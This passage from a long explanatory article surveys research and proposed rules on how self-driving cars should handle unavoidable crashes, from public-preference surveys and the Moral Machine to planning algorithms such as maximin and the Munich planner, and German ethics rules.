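| 5 | 376 | Should the law require such sacrifices? | Average agreement below the midpoint in every version |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car if the government requires it to minimise casualties? | Median of 21 out of 100, against 59 without the regulation |

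In the first survey, participants also rated the most moral way to program a car, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median answer was 85. Only 67% expected manufacturers to program cars to minimise casualties, so people generally worried more that cars would protect their passengers too much than that they would sacrifice them too readily. Imagining a relative in the car made the sacrifice seem less moral, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint. People's willingness to own the car changed much more.

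Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. "If everybody does that, then we would end up in a tragedy", Rahwan told MIT News. Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone in a town owns a self-driving car. A self-protective setting lowers the owner's yearly risk of death by one in a million but raises the risk to other people by a total of three in a million. Each owner is safer with that setting whatever the neighbours choose. But if they all choose it, other people's cars add an average of three in a million to each person's risk, which leaves the average risk two in a million higher than if nobody had chosen it.

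Governments often solve social dilemmas by making the cooperative choice compulsory. Some, for example, require vaccination before a child starts school. Participants were more willing for the law to require a sacrifice from an algorithm than from a human driver, but most still disliked the idea. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could cost lives by putting people off self-driving cars. Suppose these cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and a casualty-minimising rule would prevent another 100. If the rule deterred one buyer in a hundred, its benefit would disappear.

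The rarer the dilemmas are, the fewer lives the rule can save, and the fewer buyers it can drive away before it does more harm than good. But if the dilemmas are rare, the rule also poses very little risk to any one buyer. Survey respondents had to picture their own death, or a relative's, without being told how unlikely it was. A buyer who knew the odds might care more about the car's overall crash record.

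The participants were also imagining a product that nobody could buy yet, and Bonnefon and colleagues thought the gap in purchase intentions might not last. In 2016, Bonnefon suggested in Wiener Zeitung, an Austrian newspaper, that people might accept cars designed for everyone's safety once they thought of them as interchangeable parts of a transport system, like underground carriages. Robotaxis are more like those carriages than like family cars. A passenger who hails one does not choose its crash policy and has no easy way to find out what it is. But the company still has an incentive to protect her, because it wants her to ride again.

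What people do may also differ from what they say. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had participants drive a virtual car and choose whom to hit. The participants generally spared as many people as possible; in one condition, doing so meant sacrificing themselves. This fits the moral judgements in the surveys, but nobody risks anything in a simulator, so it is weak evidence of which car they would buy.

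### The Moral Machine

Awad and colleagues launched the Moral Machine, a website, in June 2016. It shows visitors two outcomes of an unavoidable crash and asks what the self-driving car should do. In one dilemma, the car's brakes have failed, and it can either stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. These came from more than 2.3 million people, according to the accepted manuscript of their paper.

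A program generates the dilemmas, filling each side with one to five characters from a cast of 20 that includes a baby in a pushchair, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors see 13 dilemmas in a session. One is completely random, and the other 12 cover six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: female or male, young or old, fit or unfit, high or low status, human or pet, and more or fewer characters. In every dilemma, the program also randomises which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Together with the six contrasts, these three features allow about 26 million possible dilemmas.

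The randomisation lets the researchers estimate the effect of each attribute separately. A visitor who saves three children instead of one old man may care about age, numbers or both. Over millions of dilemmas, age appears alongside many combinations of the other attributes, so their influence averages out. Statisticians call this method conjoint analysis.

The effect size is the difference between two probabilities. For age it is 0.49, which means visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. When a young group is on one side and an old group on the other, the two probabilities add up to 100%, so visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%. An effect size of 0 would mean that age made no difference, and 1 would mean that visitors always spared the young.

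The 0.49 figure does not show how many people prefer to spare the young. The effect would be 0.5 if half the visitors always spared the young and the other half chose at random, but also if every visitor spared the young three times out of four. An engineer could not use 0.49 as a weight in a car's cost function either, because it measures how consistently people choose, not how many old lives they would give up for a young one.

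Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. When a character appeared alone, visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult. They spared the criminal less often than the dog.

About 493,000 visitors answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these made much difference, and none reversed a preference. Countries differed more. For the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the researchers put the nine effect sizes on a common scale and grouped countries whose profiles were most alike. Three clusters emerged:

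- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** East Asian countries such as Japan, together with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker here.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. Visitors here had a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

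All three clusters showed a similar moderate preference for sparing people who were crossing legally and a similar weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. So a manufacturer that followed public preferences could use one rule about jaywalking everywhere, but its rule about age would have to vary by cluster.

### What happens when people can choose equality

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and the researchers acknowledge that these volunteers may not represent their countries. They defend the data by noting that the clusters match known cultural groupings, and that visitors from countries culturally closer to the United States answered more like Americans, with a correlation of 0.49. This is good evidence that the answers are not random clicks, but weaker evidence that they represent whole populations. If only university students had taken part, national differences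 might still have appeared, even though the data would have left out older people's views.

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected that the Moral Machine makes people choose between, for example, a man and a woman, without letting them answer that the car should ignore sex. Their 2020 paper, *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, describes an experiment with 2,352 people in Britain and the United States. About half, selected at random, had to choose between two options, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other half could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

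When participants had to choose whom to save, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results, and 87.7% saved women. When they could choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. In another survey, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, and the other also considered personal features such as age, sex and status. Nearly 90% chose the car that ignored personal features.

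Awad, Dsouza and colleagues replied to Bigman and Gray in the same journal. They conceded that Moral Machine visitors could not state a preference for equality, but pointed out that visitors could still have treated people equally in their choices. If millions of people had ignored age, its effect would have been close to zero. They also thought the wording of the new option was loaded, because it offered only equal treatment while the other two options contained the word "kill". It might have been less popular if it had said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately.

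Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this. In a survey of 843 people, they described the third option as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But according to the reply, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, so the wording mattered.

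The Moral Machine also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after making their choices, used sliders to show how much each attribute should count. Setting a slider to the midpoint meant that the attribute should not count at all. The table compares the three kinds of evidence.

| Attribute | Moral Machine choices | Bigman and Gray, with an equality option | Moral Machine sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
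| Number of lives | Strong preference for saving more | Saving more was the most common answer | Preference for saving more |
| Age | Strong preference for the young | About 80% chose equality | Preference for the young |
| Crossing legally | Moderate preference for the law-abiding | Equality most common at first; 53.1% favoured the law-abiding after rewording | Preference for the law-abiding |
| Sex | Weak preference for women | Nearly everyone chose equality | Equality most common |
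| Social status | Preference for high status | Large majority for equality | Equality most common |

Under all three methods, people want the car to save more lives. With the sliders or an equality option, they also want it to ignore sex and status. The main disagreement is about age. The site started each visitor's sliders at positions estimated from that visitor's forced choices, which may have kept some sliders away from the middle. But "equally" is an attractive word, and people may choose it without considering a choice between a child and an 80-year-old.

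Engineers also need a definition of equal treatment before they can implement it. If a car must hit either a child or an old man, it could choose at random, stay in its lane, or minimise expected harm without considering age itself. A respondent who ticks "equally" doesn't specify which of these policies they want. Minimising expected harm might still protect the old man more often, because the same impact tends to injure a frail person more severely.

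### The experts' answers

In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, most working in Western countries. Thirty-three had direct experience developing automated vehicles, ten worked on artificial intelligence, automation or traffic control, and three were regulators.

The interviewers described two crashes. In one, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians standing in the road. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either hit the boulder and kill the occupant or mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewers changed details to see whether the expert would change her mind. They might add people, make someone younger, or put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

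Thirteen experts kept their opinion on both crashes, eight changed it on both, and eight changed it on only one. Eleven wavered without settling on a new answer. The remaining six avoided the question. One of these said the car should toss a coin, and that people should stop using the technology if it was not good enough to make coin tosses very rare.

Seventeen experts cited the number of lives at stake, though not always for moral reasons. Two said it is harder to predict how a group will move than how one person will, so steering away from the group is safer. Ten put great weight on traffic rules, and ten on who was responsible for the danger. Eight of them refused to send the car onto the pavement however the interviewers changed the story, because the occupant had accepted the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. Hübner and White draw a similar distinction between people involved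 in a dangerous situation and people who are not.

Five experts wanted to know what kind of people were involved, and one would have sacrificed Charles Manson to save Nelson Mandela. Only three insisted that the car must protect its occupant, and one of them expected manufacturers to do this whatever anyone else thought. Milford and colleagues suspect that others might become more protective of the occupant if they imagined themselves in the car. They cite a 2023 survey by Sui, in which 460 people favoured saving the greater number when only pedestrians were in danger, but saving themselves when they were the occupants.

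Each expert faced different follow-up questions, so these counts don't show which principles mattered most to them, such as whether they cared more about rules or the number of lives at stake. The study does show that people who build these cars disagree about the same things as everyone else and often ask how the danger arose. The Moral Machine covers that question only by including pedestrians who are jaywalking.

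### Judgements about ordinary driving

Veljko Dubljević, Dario Cecchini and Sean Brantley of North Carolina State University want to study everyday choices instead, such as whether to speed, run a red light or pull over for an ambulance. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, participants in their study watch a driver in seven virtual-reality scenes and rate how moral the driver's behaviour is from one to ten.

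The researchers vary the driver's character or intentions, what the driver does, and what happens as a result, which gives eight versions of each scene. In one version, a caring parent brakes at a yellow light and gets a child to school on time. In another, an abusive parent runs a red light and causes an accident. By comparing the versions, the researchers can estimate how much people blame the driver for a bad outcome and how much for a bad decision. This matters for crash policy because a driver can run a red light without crashing, or brake properly and still be hit.

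The researchers hope to use the ratings to develop algorithms for self-driving cars, but at the time of the report they had completed only pilot tests. Applying the ratings to a car may also be difficult, because people judge a parent partly by whether she is caring or abusive, and it is unclear what would replace her character when the driver is software.

### How engineers could train a car on preferences

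Engineers could turn people's answers into a crash policy through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies also use to train chatbots. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on simulated crashes. The "head" is a software component that would take over from a car's ordinary planner when braking cannot prevent a collision. It would choose whether the car keeps going, swerves left or swerves right.

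The researchers turned each of 200 written scenarios into a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, how many passengers it carries and how many pedestrians are in each direction. They used 160 scenarios for training and 40 for testing. Then they showed human raters pairs of possible actions and asked which was more ethical.

A neural network called a reward model learned from these choices to give each action a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used since 1952. If actions A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

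P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

When actions A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's score is one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Training works backwards from raters' choices to scores. If raters preferred hitting a wall to hitting a pedestrian in 73% of comparisons, the network would learn to score the wall about one point higher. It can then score actions in scenarios that no rater has seen.

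A second network learned to choose actions by trial and error, becoming more likely over two million training steps to repeat those that earned high rewards. The reward was a weighted sum, with 0.3 on built-in safety rules and 0.7 on the reward model's score.

Mbrice and colleagues then compared its choices with a casualty-minimising label, meaning the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. It matched the label in only 42.5% of the test scenarios, or 17 out of 40. Swerving left was the correct answer in half of all 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would probably have done better. The trained network never swerved left at all. When the researchers removed the human feedback and rewarded the network directly, its accuracy reached a peak of 90.3%. (That is not a possible score on 40 scenarios, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.)

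Mbrice and colleagues also tested a label they call Kantian, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, for which the correct answer was always to stay on course. The network learned it reliably, but a program that ignored the scenario could also give the correct answer every time, so the researchers treat the result only as a check that their training software worked.

Mbrice and colleagues attribute the poor score on the casualty-minimising label to the raters, who seemed to reward self-sacrifice or inaction rather than saving the most people. There were only two raters, both from a college population and without formal training in ethics, and the researchers accept that they cannot generalise from such a small group. The experiment therefore demonstrates a method but does not show what people want.

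The result may not show what the two raters wanted. A preference for self-sacrifice does not explain why the network would swerve right but never left, and the researchers' training curves suggest that the reward model had fitted noise in the ratings. A low score on the casualty-minimising label is consistent with either explanation, because a car that had correctly learned to prefer self-sacrifice would also score badly. A better test would be whether the reward model could predict the raters' choices on new pairs.

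More raters would make the scores more stable, and the Moral Machine dataset contains many paired choices. But a reward model trained on those choices would also learn to score saving executives above saving homeless people.

### Whether a preference can justify a rule

The philosopher John Harris attacked the Moral Machine in *The Immoral Machine*, a paper whose abstract appears in the blog post *Infernal Engines* (2019). He calls the project's assumptions about cars, morality and the law "breathtakingly reckless". As he reconstructs the argument, researchers find out what the public would prefer, claim popular acceptance for it, and then treat that acceptance as a moral licence to program cars to kill some people and spare others. Harris denies that popularity can provide such a licence. An old man has the same claim not to be killed even if most people in a survey would rather the car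 hit him.

Awad and colleagues made a weaker claim than this in 2018. They wrote that the public's preferences should not necessarily be the "primary arbiter" of policy, and that officials should not treat their data as the final word. They accepted that a government might refuse to favour children, as a German ethics commission had in 2017 when it rejected distinctions based on personal features, but they thought such a government should be ready to explain itself after a car killed a child. In the same paper, though, they welcomed the chance to decide as a community what is right and to make machines follow the answer unerringly, and Harris's criticism applies to that ambition.

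The preference for sparing high-status people makes it hard to argue that cars should simply do what most people prefer. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality showed this preference more strongly, and Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may have shaped their moral choices. In the reply to Bigman and Gray, they describe the preference as a possible implicit bias that the visitors would not want cars to act on. Bigman and Gray add that a forced choice between black and white pedestrians might well reveal a bias, but nobody would take it as a reason to build racist cars. Both teams are therefore willing to set some preferences aside, and they need a moral reason for doing so that does not itself depend on counting preferences.

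People don't always have a single preference for regulators to follow. The same person may approve of self-sacrificing cars, refuse to buy one and oppose a law requiring them. Greene made a similar point in Wiener Zeitung about the six surveys, saying that people have to work out how to make their own values clear and consistent before they can give machines values.

The case for following public preferences is stronger when the choice is between policies that are all morally acceptable. In the invented example of cars overtaking cyclists, gaps of 1.3 and 1.5 metres lead to the same number of deaths but divide them differently between cyclists and car occupants. Neither gap singles out anyone by age, sex or status. If cyclists and car users were given the figures and consulted fairly, a regulator could reasonably cite the result as a reason for choosing one gap. This would give the public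 a much smaller role than choosing who dies in a crash, and it would require different questions from the Moral Machine's, such as how much extra risk people would accept in their own cars to make cyclists safer.

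## Rules proposed for unavoidable crashes

A self-driving car that cannot avoid putting someone at serious risk needs a rule for choosing a manoeuvre based on its estimates. Philosophers and engineers have proposed minimising total harm, protecting whoever is in most danger, forbidding certain manoeuvres regardless of the total harm, and letting the owner choose. In many crashes these rules all lead to the same manoeuvre, so showing how they differ requires a carefully constructed case.

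In one hypothetical case, a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car carrying one occupant. The car can brake in its lane or swerve onto a cycle track where two cyclists are riding. The cyclists did nothing to create the danger and are safe if the car stays in its lane.

| Risk of death | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.20 | 0 |
| First cyclist | 0 | 0.11 |
| Second cyclist | 0 | 0.11 |
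| Occupant | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| **Expected deaths** | **0.21** | **0.26** |
| **Highest risk to any one person** | **0.20** | **0.11** |

### Least expected harm

The simplest rule picks the path with the lowest expected harm, giving everyone's injuries equal weight. It minimises the sum of probability times severity:

Σ *pᵢ* × *sᵢ*

The example counts only deaths, so the rule compares 0.21 with 0.26 and the car brakes. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) describes a planner of this kind. It calculates a risk value for each road user on each candidate path and selects the path with the lowest overall risk.

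The best argument for the rule is that people would choose it before they knew who they would be in the crash. Suppose someone knew only that she was equally likely to be any of these four people. Her risk of death would be 5.25% if the car braked and 6.5% if it swerved, so she would want it to brake. Everyone else in her position would want the same, and nobody could say that the rule had ignored their interests.

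But people aren't equally likely to be in each role in a crash. Someone who can't afford a car will rarely be the occupant, so a rule that is good for the average road user may be bad for her.

The rule is hardest to defend when it shifts danger onto people who were safe for a tiny reduction in total harm. If each cyclist's risk of death from the swerve were 0.08 instead of 0.11, the total for swerving would fall to 0.20 and the car would swerve. Two people who had been in no danger would then each face an 8% risk of death to reduce expected deaths by 0.01. The software's estimates are unlikely to be accurate enough to show that this reduction is real.

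### Maximin

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Leben proposed an algorithm based on John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked which principles people would agree on if they did not know who they would turn out to be. He thought they would guard against the worst position they might end up in. Leben's car estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre, then picks the manoeuvre whose worst-off person has the best chance. When the only injury in question is death, that means minimising

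max (*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ*)

The worst-off person faces a risk of 0.20 if the car brakes and 0.11 if it swerves, so the car swerves under maximin, even though swerving kills more people on average.

The same thought experiment therefore supports opposite manoeuvres, depending on how people should choose when they do not know which position they will occupy. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should treat every position as equally likely, while Rawls thought they should not base their choice on probabilities.

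Maximin can also be defended without a thought experiment. Nobody in the crash suffers 0.26 of a death. The pedestrian can object to a 20% risk, and each cyclist to an 11% risk. On this view, the cyclists' objections don't add up to a larger objection, because no single person bears their combined risk.

Maximin can lead to many more deaths when more people are at risk. Suppose the two cyclists were instead a club of 20, each with a 19% risk of death if the car swerves. Swerving would kill 3.84 people on average, against 0.21 for braking. Maximin would still require the car to swerve, because the highest risk to any one person would be 19% rather than 20%. Few people would accept this. The rule is also sensitive to small errors, since a mistake of two percentage points in estimating the pedestrian's risk could reverse the car's choice.

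### Protecting people who are not involved

Another group of rules limits what the car may do before it counts anything. One version forbids any path that adds noticeably to the risk of someone uninvolved. If *j* is an uninvolved person and ε is a small tolerance, the car may take a path only if

*pⱼ*(path) ≤ *pⱼ*(braking in lane) + ε

and it then chooses the least harmful of the paths that remain. Swerving raises each cyclist's risk from 0 to 0.11, so the rule excludes it and the car brakes. The reasoning resembles Thomson's about the man on the footbridge. The cyclists have a claim not to have someone else's danger moved onto them, and a better total does not cancel it.

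The rule's effect then depends on the tolerance, ε. With a tolerance of zero, the car could hardly steer, since almost any movement raises somebody's risk a little. With a tolerance of 1%, the car would have to brake even if braking would almost certainly kill five pedestrians and swerving would give one cyclist a 2% risk. Raising the tolerance with the number of lives at stake would avoid this result but bring back the weighing of totals that the rule was meant to limit.

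A stricter rule would forbid redirecting harm at all. This rule only makes sense if the car already has a course to be redirected from. Maximilian Geisslinger, an engineer at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and four colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a car's planner has no such course, unlike a trolley, which is already set for one track. The planner calculates and compares many paths, and staying in lane is only one of them. A defender of the rule can reply that the law could make braking in lane the default. Drivers and pedestrians would come to rely on it, and on Woollard's account of doing and allowing harm, such expectations can make a moral difference.

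A narrower rule forbids only the use of a person as a means. In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Paulo and Kirchmair (2025) adapt the footbridge case to cars. An empty self-driving car whose brakes have failed is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a small self-driving car with one passenger into its path. They hold that a car may turn away from a larger group even if it then hits someone else, but that nobody may sacrifice the passenger in the small car.

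A planner could test for this by simulating the same manoeuvre with the person removed. The small car would still block the runaway without its passenger, but the manoeuvre would achieve nothing if the car were removed too. The result therefore depends on whether the simulation removes only the passenger or the car as well. This is an old difficulty in the philosophy of double effect, and it matters more here because software needs an exact answer. The test is easy to apply in the worked example. Swerving would save the pedestrian just as well if the cyclists were not there, so the car does not use them as means, and a ban on doing so would not stop it from swerving.

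### Kant and "rightful machines"

*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, a paper on machine ethics, starts from Immanuel Kant's distinction between duties of right and duties of virtue. Duties of right belong to justice and concern outward behaviour, and a state may enforce them. Nobody can enforce duties of virtue, which belong to ethics, because a person who helps others only to escape punishment is not acting for an ethical reason. According to Kant, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law.

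The paper argues that engineers should build machines to follow only duties of right. A car can satisfy these duties without any motive, just as someone who keeps a contract purely out of fear of a lawsuit has still kept it. A car that enforced popular ethical opinions would impose some people's ethics on others by force.

This distinction gives a quick answer to the footbridge case. The duty not to kill the heavy man is a duty of right, while the duty to rescue the five is only an ethical one. Nobody else may force the man to sacrifice himself, even if he ought to do so.

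Foot's tram driver is a harder case, because he has a duty of right not to kill the one man and the same duty to each of the five. Foot thought the driver should break as few of these duties as possible. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* objects that if justice forbids violating one person's rights to save many lives, it is unclear why it should allow violating one person's rights to avoid violating five people's. It argues instead that a state cannot justly enforce contradictory duties, since nobody could obey them all, so a public authority has to revise the duties until they are consistent. The authority may decide in favor of the one or the five, and different places may decide differently, provided they follow a fair procedure.

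The paper's example is a car that must either hit five people who are crossing a motorway illegally or swerve and kill a motorcyclist. If manufacturers must pay for every death regardless of fault, they will program the car to swerve, because one death costs less than five. They will program it to drive on if victims who are at fault cannot receive compensation. According to the paper, both results are legitimate.

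The paper makes a good case that a legislature, not a company, should settle such conflicts, but it doesn't help the legislature decide how. In the worked example, it requires a law but doesn't specify whether the law should make the car brake or swerve. The motorcyclist example also fits the argument badly. The paper limits its claim to conflicts in which neither side has a better claim because the other is at fault, yet the five people on the motorway are breaking the law. The legislature in each place also decided only who pays compensation, and the manufacturers' costs then determined whom cars would hit.

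### Letting the owner choose

The legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" in 2017. This is a control that lets the people in the car choose its crash policy, from putting others first, through impartiality, to putting themselves first. In a cost function, the knob sets a weight *w* on the occupant's risk:

*w* × (occupant's risk) + (sum of everyone else's risks)

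The argument for a knob that lets passengers choose whether the car protects them or others is that human drivers already make this choice, if only by instinct. Some would steer into a ditch to spare a stranger and others would not, and the law does not normally require drivers to risk their lives for others. A knob would leave the decision, and responsibility for it, with the person whose life is at stake.

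In the worked example the knob makes no difference, because braking is safer both for the occupant and for the other three people taken together. Suppose the car could also steer into a wall, with a 0.15 risk of death for the occupant and none for anyone else. The weighted risk is then 0.20 + 0.01*w* for braking and 0.15*w* for hitting the wall. At an impartial setting (*w* = 1), these come to 0.21 and 0.15, so the car steers into the wall. Once *w* exceeds about 1.43, it brakes and stays in its lane. If the owner values her own life one and a half times as much as a stranger's, the car therefore leaves the pedestrian with a 20% risk of death to reduce her own risk from 15% to 1%.

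Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (not the Müller who wrote *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*) argued in the same year for one mandatory setting. They describe letting owners choose as a prisoner's dilemma, with the same structure as the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues found in their surveys. Even people who would happily ride in impartial cars have a reason to choose a selfish setting once they suspect that others will. Gogoll and Müller draw the firmer conclusion that a mandatory setting is in each owner's own interest, because only a mandatory setting can give her the safer roads she wants.

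This argument is convincing against selfish settings. It is less convincing against a knob that turns only towards protecting other people, since an owner who accepts extra risk gives her neighbours no reason to protect themselves. But an owner who sets such a knob would also be choosing for her passengers, including children. A robotaxi has no owner on board, and the company would have to decide whether strangers sharing a ride could each have a say in the setting.

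### A planner that combines several principles

Because each rule gives the wrong answer in some cases, engineers have tried combining several. The best-known attempt is *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), developed at TUM and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. The algorithm uses five principles: minimise overall risk, give priority to the worst-off, treat people equally, take account of responsibility, and stay below a maximum acceptable risk.

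For every candidate path, the planner calculates each road user's risk, meaning the expected harm to that person. The collision probability comes from a neural network's predictions of where other road users will go. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends largely on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed:

Δ*v*(A) = *m*(B) ÷ (*m*(A) + *m*(B)) × √(*v*(A)² + *v*(B)² − 2*v*(A)*v*(B) cos α)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with her bicycle, she undergoes 94% of the change in speed and the car 6%. The researchers used American crash records to convert the change in speed into a probability of serious injury, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. They left out age, sex and every other personal characteristic.

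Next the planner sorts the paths by validity. It considers a path that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk only if no better one exists. For example, a car behind a group of cyclists will stay there if overtaking them would be too risky. For each acceptable path, the planner adds the penalty for risk to the penalties for discomfort and delay. If no path is acceptable, it compares the paths by risk alone.

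The cost of risk contains the other four principles:

cost = *w*(B) × *J*(B) + *w*(E) × *J*(E) + *w*(M) × *J*(M) − *w*(B) × *J*(R)

- ***J*(B), overall risk,** is the average of everyone's risks.
- ***J*(E), equality,** is the average difference between one person's risk and another's.
- ***J*(M), maximin,** is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power of at least 1 so that it does not dominate the other terms.
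- ***J*(R), responsibility,** adds up the risks of the people who helped to create the danger, each multiplied by a number from 0 up to but not including 1.

The responsibility term makes the car somewhat less protective of a person who breaks traffic rules. Drivers of heavy vehicles also bear a little responsibility just for the danger they bring to the road. Nobody's responsibility value can reach 1, because the overall-risk calculation would then ignore the risk to that person.

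Applying the formula to the worked example, with equal weights and nobody responsible, gives a surprising result.

| Term | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 0.0525 | 0.0650 |
| Equality | 0.1017 | 0.0667 |
| Maximin | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1.1542** | **1.1317** |

The car swerves because this spreads the risk more evenly, which outweighs the extra expected deaths. The maximin term doesn't affect the choice, because it ignores probability and somebody could die either way. If the pedestrian had stepped out illegally and had a responsibility value of 0.5, braking would again be the preferred option.

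The equality term can also lead the planner to choose pointless harm. Suppose a second way of braking gives each cyclist a 1% risk of death and helps nobody. The overall-risk term rises by 0.0050, but the equality term falls by 0.0067, so with equal weights the planner would choose it over ordinary braking. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, because it seems absurd to improve a situation by making some people worse off and nobody better off. In this case, the planner would choose ordinary braking if the weight on equality were below three-quarters of the weight on overall risk. Geisslinger and colleagues do not recommend particular weights, and think society should agree on them.

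The researchers did use equal weights in their tests, which covered 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous. They compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which did not consider risk at all. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the car's own risk was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. The risks to other people were clearly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, who still faced more risk than anyone else.

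In the simulated crashes, however, other road users as a group suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. The researchers attributed this to the small number of crashes and to inaccuracies in their risk model. They also left the responsibility principle out of the tests, because the other vehicles and pedestrians followed fixed paths whatever the car did. The results show that a planner can protect others without making its own passengers much worse off, but not that this mix of principles is better than minimising expected harm alone, because the study did not include a planner that did only that.

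### What followed the Munich planner

TUM (2023) announced that it would test the software on real roads in its research vehicle, EDGAR, and released the code for anyone to use. In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied that some of the principles had been taken out of context and could directly oppose one another. The worked example supports the second claim, since the equality term favors swerving and the overall-risk term favors braking. This may not be a flaw, because people who care about both equality and total harm face the same conflict, and a weighted sum at least shows how a particular car resolves it.

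Other engineers rank road users instead of assigning them weights. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a planner that reduces the risk to the highest-ranked road users first. A ranking is easier to explain than a set of weights, but a tiny benefit to someone at the top outweighs any harm to people further down.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. A self-driving car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may have detected enough room to pull in, but the other driver does not know what it will do. The paper's own planner estimates each risk twice, once using the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once using the other road user's uncertainty about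 the car. It can minimise the risk from the car's point of view, the risk from other road users' point of view, or the average of the two.

They ran it in 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merging and motorway driving. Compared with the setting that counted only the car's own risk, the averaged setting raised the car's risk by about 7 to 9% and lowered the risk per other road user by 8 to 22%. The setting that counted only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put so much risk on the car. At one T-junction, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle when only its own risk counted, but stopped and let the vehicle pass under the other settings.

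These percentages measure the planner's own risk score, not crashes. Part of the score is how uncertain other drivers are about what the car will do, and the researchers set that uncertainty by hand because there are few good models of it yet. A car with a better score may be more predictable without being less likely to hit anyone. Still, predictability helps other people protect themselves, and none of the simpler rules takes it into account.

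### German and European law

German lawyers were discussing crash dilemmas half a century before Foot. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can no longer stop and can only choose whom to hit. Kohler thought the law certainly should not punish the driver for steering towards one person instead of another. But excusing a driver afterwards is different from approving a rule in advance. Germany had to consider whether to approve such rules when its transport ministry set up an ethics commission on automated driving.

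In rule 8 of its 2017 report, the commission stated that genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, depend on the specific situation, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way beyond ethical question. It explained that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be blameworthy, and that it is hard to turn a court's judgement about one driver's emergency into an instruction for a fleet of cars.

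Rule 9 contains four separate statements about unavoidable accidents:

- Software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- It must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

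The commission's members did not agree on how to reconcile the ban on offsetting victims with the permission to reduce injuries. They cited a judgment of Germany's constitutional court about shooting down a hijacked aircraft, which held that the state may not treat innocent people merely as a means of saving others. They also considered the argument that a policy lowering every road user's risk equally was in the interest of its eventual victims too, because nobody knew beforehand who they would be. The commission declined to conclude from this that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but it allowed that minimising harm might be permissible when everyone concerned is already in immediate danger.

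In the worked example, rule 9 favours braking if the cyclists count as uninvolved. But they may count as involved under Hübner and White's distinction, because they take part in traffic.

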